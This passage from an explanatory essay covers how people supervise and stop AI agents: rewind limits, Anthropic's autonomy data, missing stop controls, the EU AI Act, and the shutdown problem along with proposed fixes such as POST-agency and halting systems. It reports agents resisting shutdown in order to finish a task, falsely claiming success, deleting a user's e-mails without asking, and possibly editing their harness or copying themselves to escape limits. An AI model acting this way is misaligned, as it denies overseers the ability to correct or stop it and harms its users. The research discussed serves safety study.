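Compensation is more reliable at restoring the shop's records than at satisfying the customer. It also requires a log of the steps the agent completed, and someone has to write the compensating steps in advance.

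An agent's changes are easier to undo in coding because most of the work is in files. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages and can restore files to that point, but Anthropic notes that this covers only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent deleted `orders.py` with a shell command, rewinding wouldn't bring it back. It also wouldn't reverse the edits of most sub-agents. GitHub's agent skips files larger than 10 MB and can't restore files from a turn that changed more than 500. According to one passage on GitHub's page, a rewind leaves the user's own edits in place, but according to a warning on the same page, it reverts them.

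Version control is a better safeguard for anything important. If a project uses Git, the standard version-control program, Codex runs scheduled jobs in a separate copy of the files, so the user can discard an interrupted job without touching the main copy. Discarding the copy doesn't undo changes the agent has made to a database or withdraw a package it has published.

### How people supervise agents

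The best data on how people use these controls come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

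By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

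Few of these interruptions look like emergencies. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. People use the interrupt key routinely, but these figures don't measure whether they would press it in time to prevent serious damage.

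Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions are useful only if the model recognises its own uncertainty, and the agent in Yue's inbox did not stop to ask.

The customers' agents had less supervision on harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that it tended to label calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

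Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. This is less reassuring for long runs. If such actions were spread evenly, a run of 200 tool calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as customer service, since about half of the calls came from software engineering. An average dominated by file edits offers little reassurance to a company whose agent sends e-mails all day.

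Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, but the practical argument is strong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" without paying close attention. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, agrees that clicking "OK" every few steps won't keep people safe. The data support the claim that users abandon step-by-step approval, but they don't show that watching and interrupting is equally safe. An interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so approval still makes sense for the rare action that nobody can undo.

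### Agents without a documented stop

To interrupt an agent, people also need a control for doing so. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result.

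Some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents or withdraw the deployment. To halt one faulty refund run, the shop might then also have to halt the agents that answer questions about deliveries. Staff might hesitate to do this, and the delay would be expensive. They could also take time to notice the problem. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

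The index covers public information up to the end of 2025, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test the controls. So an agent may have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention, or its documented stop button may leave background work running. Only four developers sent substantive comments when asked to check the entries.

### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act will require a way to stop some of these systems, those classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or an equivalent that leaves it "in a safe state".

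The wording requires more than many current interrupt keys provide. It refers to the system, so a button that ended the loop but left a background job running would be hard to defend. However, the article doesn't define a safe state, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The power to reverse an output also doesn't help when its effects are irreversible.

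The requirement applies only to high-risk uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Screening job applicants would probably qualify, but the date repair and the kettle refund probably wouldn't. The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the law firm ECIJA reports in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that the Commission considers agents fully covered. Another firm, Arthur Cox, says that draft guidelines extend the high-risk rules to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore couldn't easily escape the rules by dividing the screening among several agents.

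These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Lawyers doubt that the Act suits agents well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that legislators wrote the Act before agents were widely used. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first task is to list every external action the agent can take, along with its data flows and connected systems. For the hiring agent, the list might include the applicant database, the calendar and the e-mail account. Someone who stopped that agent halfway through 300 applications would have to check all three to find out who had already received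 a rejection.

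## Does a task with an end make an agent safe?

A stop button would matter less if agents reliably stopped by themselves once they had done enough. An agent told to repair a date function doesn't need money, influence or another year of running time, and when the tests pass it has nothing left to do. This suggests a reassuring argument with four premises:

1. The agent has a task with an end.
2. Once it has done the task, it has no reason to act further.
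3. An agent with no reason to act stops.
4. An agent that has stopped does no more harm.

If all four premises hold, the harm the agent can do has a limit. The successful repair of `parse_date` fits them well. But each premise fails for some agents, and even when all four hold, the limit may still allow serious harm.

### Harm before and after the end

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails had a task with an end, and it would presumably have stopped when no old e-mails were left. That would have been too late to prevent any of the damage, because completing the task meant deleting all of those e-mails.

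How much an agent can do before it stops depends on its permissions. If it can take at most N actions, and no single action can cost more than h, the total cost is at most

N × h.

If a refund agent can make 50 payments of up to $100 each without approval, it can wrongly pay out at most $5,000. Without the $100 limit, one mistaken payment could empty the account, even if the agent stopped immediately afterwards.

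Some costs keep growing after the run has ended. If the agent leaves something behind that costs r an hour, and people take T hours to find and remove it, the limit becomes

N × h + r × T.

In the DN42 case, the machines an agent rented added to the bill in this way. Faulty code can also do harm in this way, but less visibly. If the shop releases the date library with the special case for 5 April in it, every invoice with that date will be wrong until someone finds the line, and the agent's stop condition has no effect on how long that takes.

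### Never certain enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an agent may still have reason to act after finishing its task. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made ten, it might have miscounted. Checking again would make success slightly more certain, and the agent gains nothing by stopping. Building better equipment for checking might help too, so even a small, fixed goal could lead the agent to gather resources without limit.

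Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. The checks raise its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that maximises its chance of success and faces no penalty for checking will never stop. If each check carried a penalty of 0.1 percentage points, the agent would stop after three, because the fourth would gain only 0.0625.

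A target of ten paperclips limits how many the agent makes, but not how much effort it puts into making them. Nate Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, illustrates the same problem with the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. A broom whose only goal is a full cauldron prefers a 99.99% chance of filling it to a 99.9% chance. Soares uses the word "Task" for a goal with bounds on space, time, how fully it can be achieved and the effort it takes. A deadline sets only the time bound. If the goal is ten paperclips by noon, the agent can't change whether it succeeded after noon, but until then it still has a reason to use everything within reach.

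Another remedy is to build an agent that accepts a good enough result, for example by stopping once it is 99% certain that it has finished the task. This ends the checking, but the agent could still use extreme methods, since taking over a factory to count the paperclips would also make it more than 99% certain.

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that takes every available gain, however small, and nobody has shown that present LLM agents maximise anything. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that philosophers dispute whether goal maximisation describes AI agents well. The evidence so far suggests that agents check their work too little, not too much. Models building towers from blocks took fewer measurements than they could have, and many failed runs ended in claims of success that a single query would have disproved. Some agents did continue after reaching their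 goal, but they seem to have failed to notice that the task was finished rather than to have sought more certainty.

These observations cover current models, whose behaviour could change with training. Developers have good reasons to penalise unverified claims of success, but doing so also rewards agents for checking more. The extra checking is harmless while it uses tokens from a limited budget, but less so if the agent can buy more computing power.

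### Work that never finishes

Some tasks have no end. An agent told to keep the shop's website running can't finish, because the site could always fail in the next minute. Researchers in planning call this a maintenance goal, in contrast to an achievement goal such as repairing a function. An agent with a maintenance goal fails if it stops. Getting more people to sign up has no end either.

A developer can cut such work into pieces. Every hour, a timer could start an agent that checks the website, repairs what it can and stops. Each run then has an end, but the series doesn't. If one run in 10,000 does serious damage, the chance of at least one such run in a year is

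1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 58%.

Short runs do let a person review each result before the next run begins. A programmer who reads the changes after each repair can catch a special case before ten later repairs depend on it. This advantage disappears if a timer or an outer loop starts the next run without waiting for that review.

### Limits that don't depend on motives

The best reply to Bostrom's paperclip example is that a harness can end a run even if the agent isn't satisfied with the result. A cap of 50 steps stops an agent that would otherwise check its work again, and it works whether or not the agent has any desires.

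Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a similar case. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people could shut it down and cannot prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. If an agent could disable its own off switch, whether it stopped would also depend on its own goals.

Most LLM agents fall between these cases. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't change the counter in its harness. A coding agent with full access to the user's machine might be able to edit the harness's settings, or start a second copy of itself with a fresh budget. So a hard limit is only as dependable as the barrier between the agent and the program that enforces the limit. The limit also has to be set in advance, so it doesn't help when a person discovers at step 10 that the agent should stop.

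### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the shutdown problem in 2015. In Thornley's version, it is the problem of designing an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that never did anything would easily meet the first two requirements, but meeting all three is hard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why with the remark "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Fetching coffee is a task with an end, but an agent that cares only about fetching it has a reason to avoid shutdown until the coffee arrives.

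Thornley proves three theorems about agents that act as if they had beliefs and preferences. The first is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about the results.

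The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference one way or the other. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, for any fixed run length, prefers to find more of them. It might find from zero to five facts in a short run, or from zero to five in a long one, so there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Under the theorem's conditions, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

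According to the third theorem, a patient agent, one that will sometimes accept less now for more later, will in some cases also accept less now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to do this. Developers can't simply train patience away, because it is useful in an agent that has to run tests before it edits code.

### Does a request to stop change the agent's mind?

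Thorstad accepts the first theorem but argues that it describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once a person asks it to.

A shutdown request can change the agent's choice because it is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent should expect worse results from continuing. An agent that cares about people's wishes also wouldn't be indifferent to tampering with the button after a request, which violates one of Thornley's conditions.

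The first of these depends on how seriously the agent takes the request. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if it leads to a disaster, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the chance of a disaster, continuing is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p.

With p at 1%, continuing is worth 8.9. If a request raises p to 20%, continuing is worth −12 and the agent should stop. If the request raises p only to 5%, continuing is still worth 4.5. An agent confident in its own judgement might therefore carry on, and a refund agent could be very confident even if it has misread the shop's policy.

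Thornley argues that it is hard to train agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that sometimes failing to do what people want is far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a good objection to his target, the use of the theorem as evidence of existential risk. It is less helpful to a shop that wants to stop a faulty refund run, because an agent that gives considerable weight to people's wishes can still do expensive damage.

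Other formal arguments, the best known by Alexander Turner and colleagues, try to show that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do under most rearrangements of them. Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Real models generalise much better than this, so we can learn little about them from the theorem.

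Experiments have found that some models resist shutdown in order to finish a task. Thorstad considers this good evidence that some systems resist in some situations, but not that they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. The leading study covered a single task that involved no serious harm. The resistance that remained under clear instructions came largely from one of its thirteen models, and later work suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of the rest. More recently, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, found overall non-compliance rates between 0.8% and 3.6% in three settings. These rates are low, but some agents gave their unfinished task as a reason for carrying on, which counts against the idea that a task with an end is a safeguard in itself.

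### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run. The agent may rank runs of equal length in almost any way that makes it useful, but it has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

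Thornley proves that such an agent is neutral if it also meets some further conditions that competent agents should meet. Neutral means that it never gives anything up just to make a longer or shorter run more likely. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or use one paperclip's worth of effort to resist it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
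| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown, while a neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip for both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it, even though its goal is of no use to anyone. The proposal is attractive because it is meant to work when developers have failed to give the agent the right goal.

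Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says you shouldn't pay because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as people prefer freedom to jail. The neutral agent has no preference between an early and a late end, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

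That answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about lost performance, because the user may well prefer the longer run. Thorstad describes a computer game in which an agent can press a button to extend play from two steps to five and collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral between the two lengths chooses each half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax".

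Thornley argues that neutral agents can still invest for the future. In one example, an agent can add either $1 to the user's account now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Under an extended form of neutrality, the agent adds up the results of the short and long runs, ignoring how likely each is. Waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so it waits. But if the later payment were $1.50, waiting would score only 1.5, and the agent would take the dollar even though waiting would earn about $1.49 on average. Developers could reduce such losses by training the agent to give more weight to longer runs, which Thornley's method allows.

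Neutrality also leaves some gaps. A neutral agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also create helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since that is easier than training a new model, and the copies would be neutral too. Neither extra shutdown methods nor neutral copies would limit the harm an agent does before anyone tries to shut it down.

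### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose designing AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. They begin with Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to other questions about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Melo and colleagues define a system as aligned if a judge function approves its output for every input, so no program can correctly decide whether every possible AI system is aligned. They acknowledge that this applies an established theorem and isn't new mathematics.

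Despite the theorem, people can still check particular systems. If a neural network always halts and its input is L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output. This is rarely practical. For an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a computer testing a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Even if a program always halts, it may be impossible to check whether it is ever harmful. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program for n steps, and output something harmful only if the other program has finished by then. It halts for every n, but to determine whether it is ever harmful, a checker would have to determine whether the other program ever finishes, which is the halting problem. To guarantee that harm can be checked, the number of possible inputs must also be finite, as it is for the networks that Melo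 and colleagues describe.

Melo and colleagues also suggest an easier method: apply J to each output as the system runs and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one, so that the system produces only approved outputs. However, they assume that J already exists, and writing it is most of the problem. For the refund agent, a J that checked one payment at a time would miss a large refund split into small ones, so it would need to check the whole run.

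Melo and colleagues recognise that loops can undo the guarantee. A language model that always stops after a fixed number of tokens may sit inside an agent loop that never stops. One of their solutions is a counter for the whole system, much like a hard limit. Another is to build a cost for time into what the agent maximises:

U = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising until it exceeds any possible reward. This would supply the cost that was missing from the paperclip example, so at some point another check would no longer be worth the time.

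The counter is the stronger solution because it works whatever the agent is trying to do. The time penalty works only if training has produced an agent that maximises U, and nobody knows how to ensure that. A rising penalty also encourages the agent to rush. An agent repairing `parse_date`, for example, could raise its score by skipping the last test run if R(s) didn't depend on the tests.

Melo and colleagues state that halting does not guarantee alignment and only makes it something a program could check. They add that the same methods could produce a provably misaligned system. A short script that deletes every e-mail in an inbox and then exits is guaranteed to halt, and a programmer could prove this before running it. The guarantee limits how many actions the script can take, but the damage they can do depends on the script's permissions.
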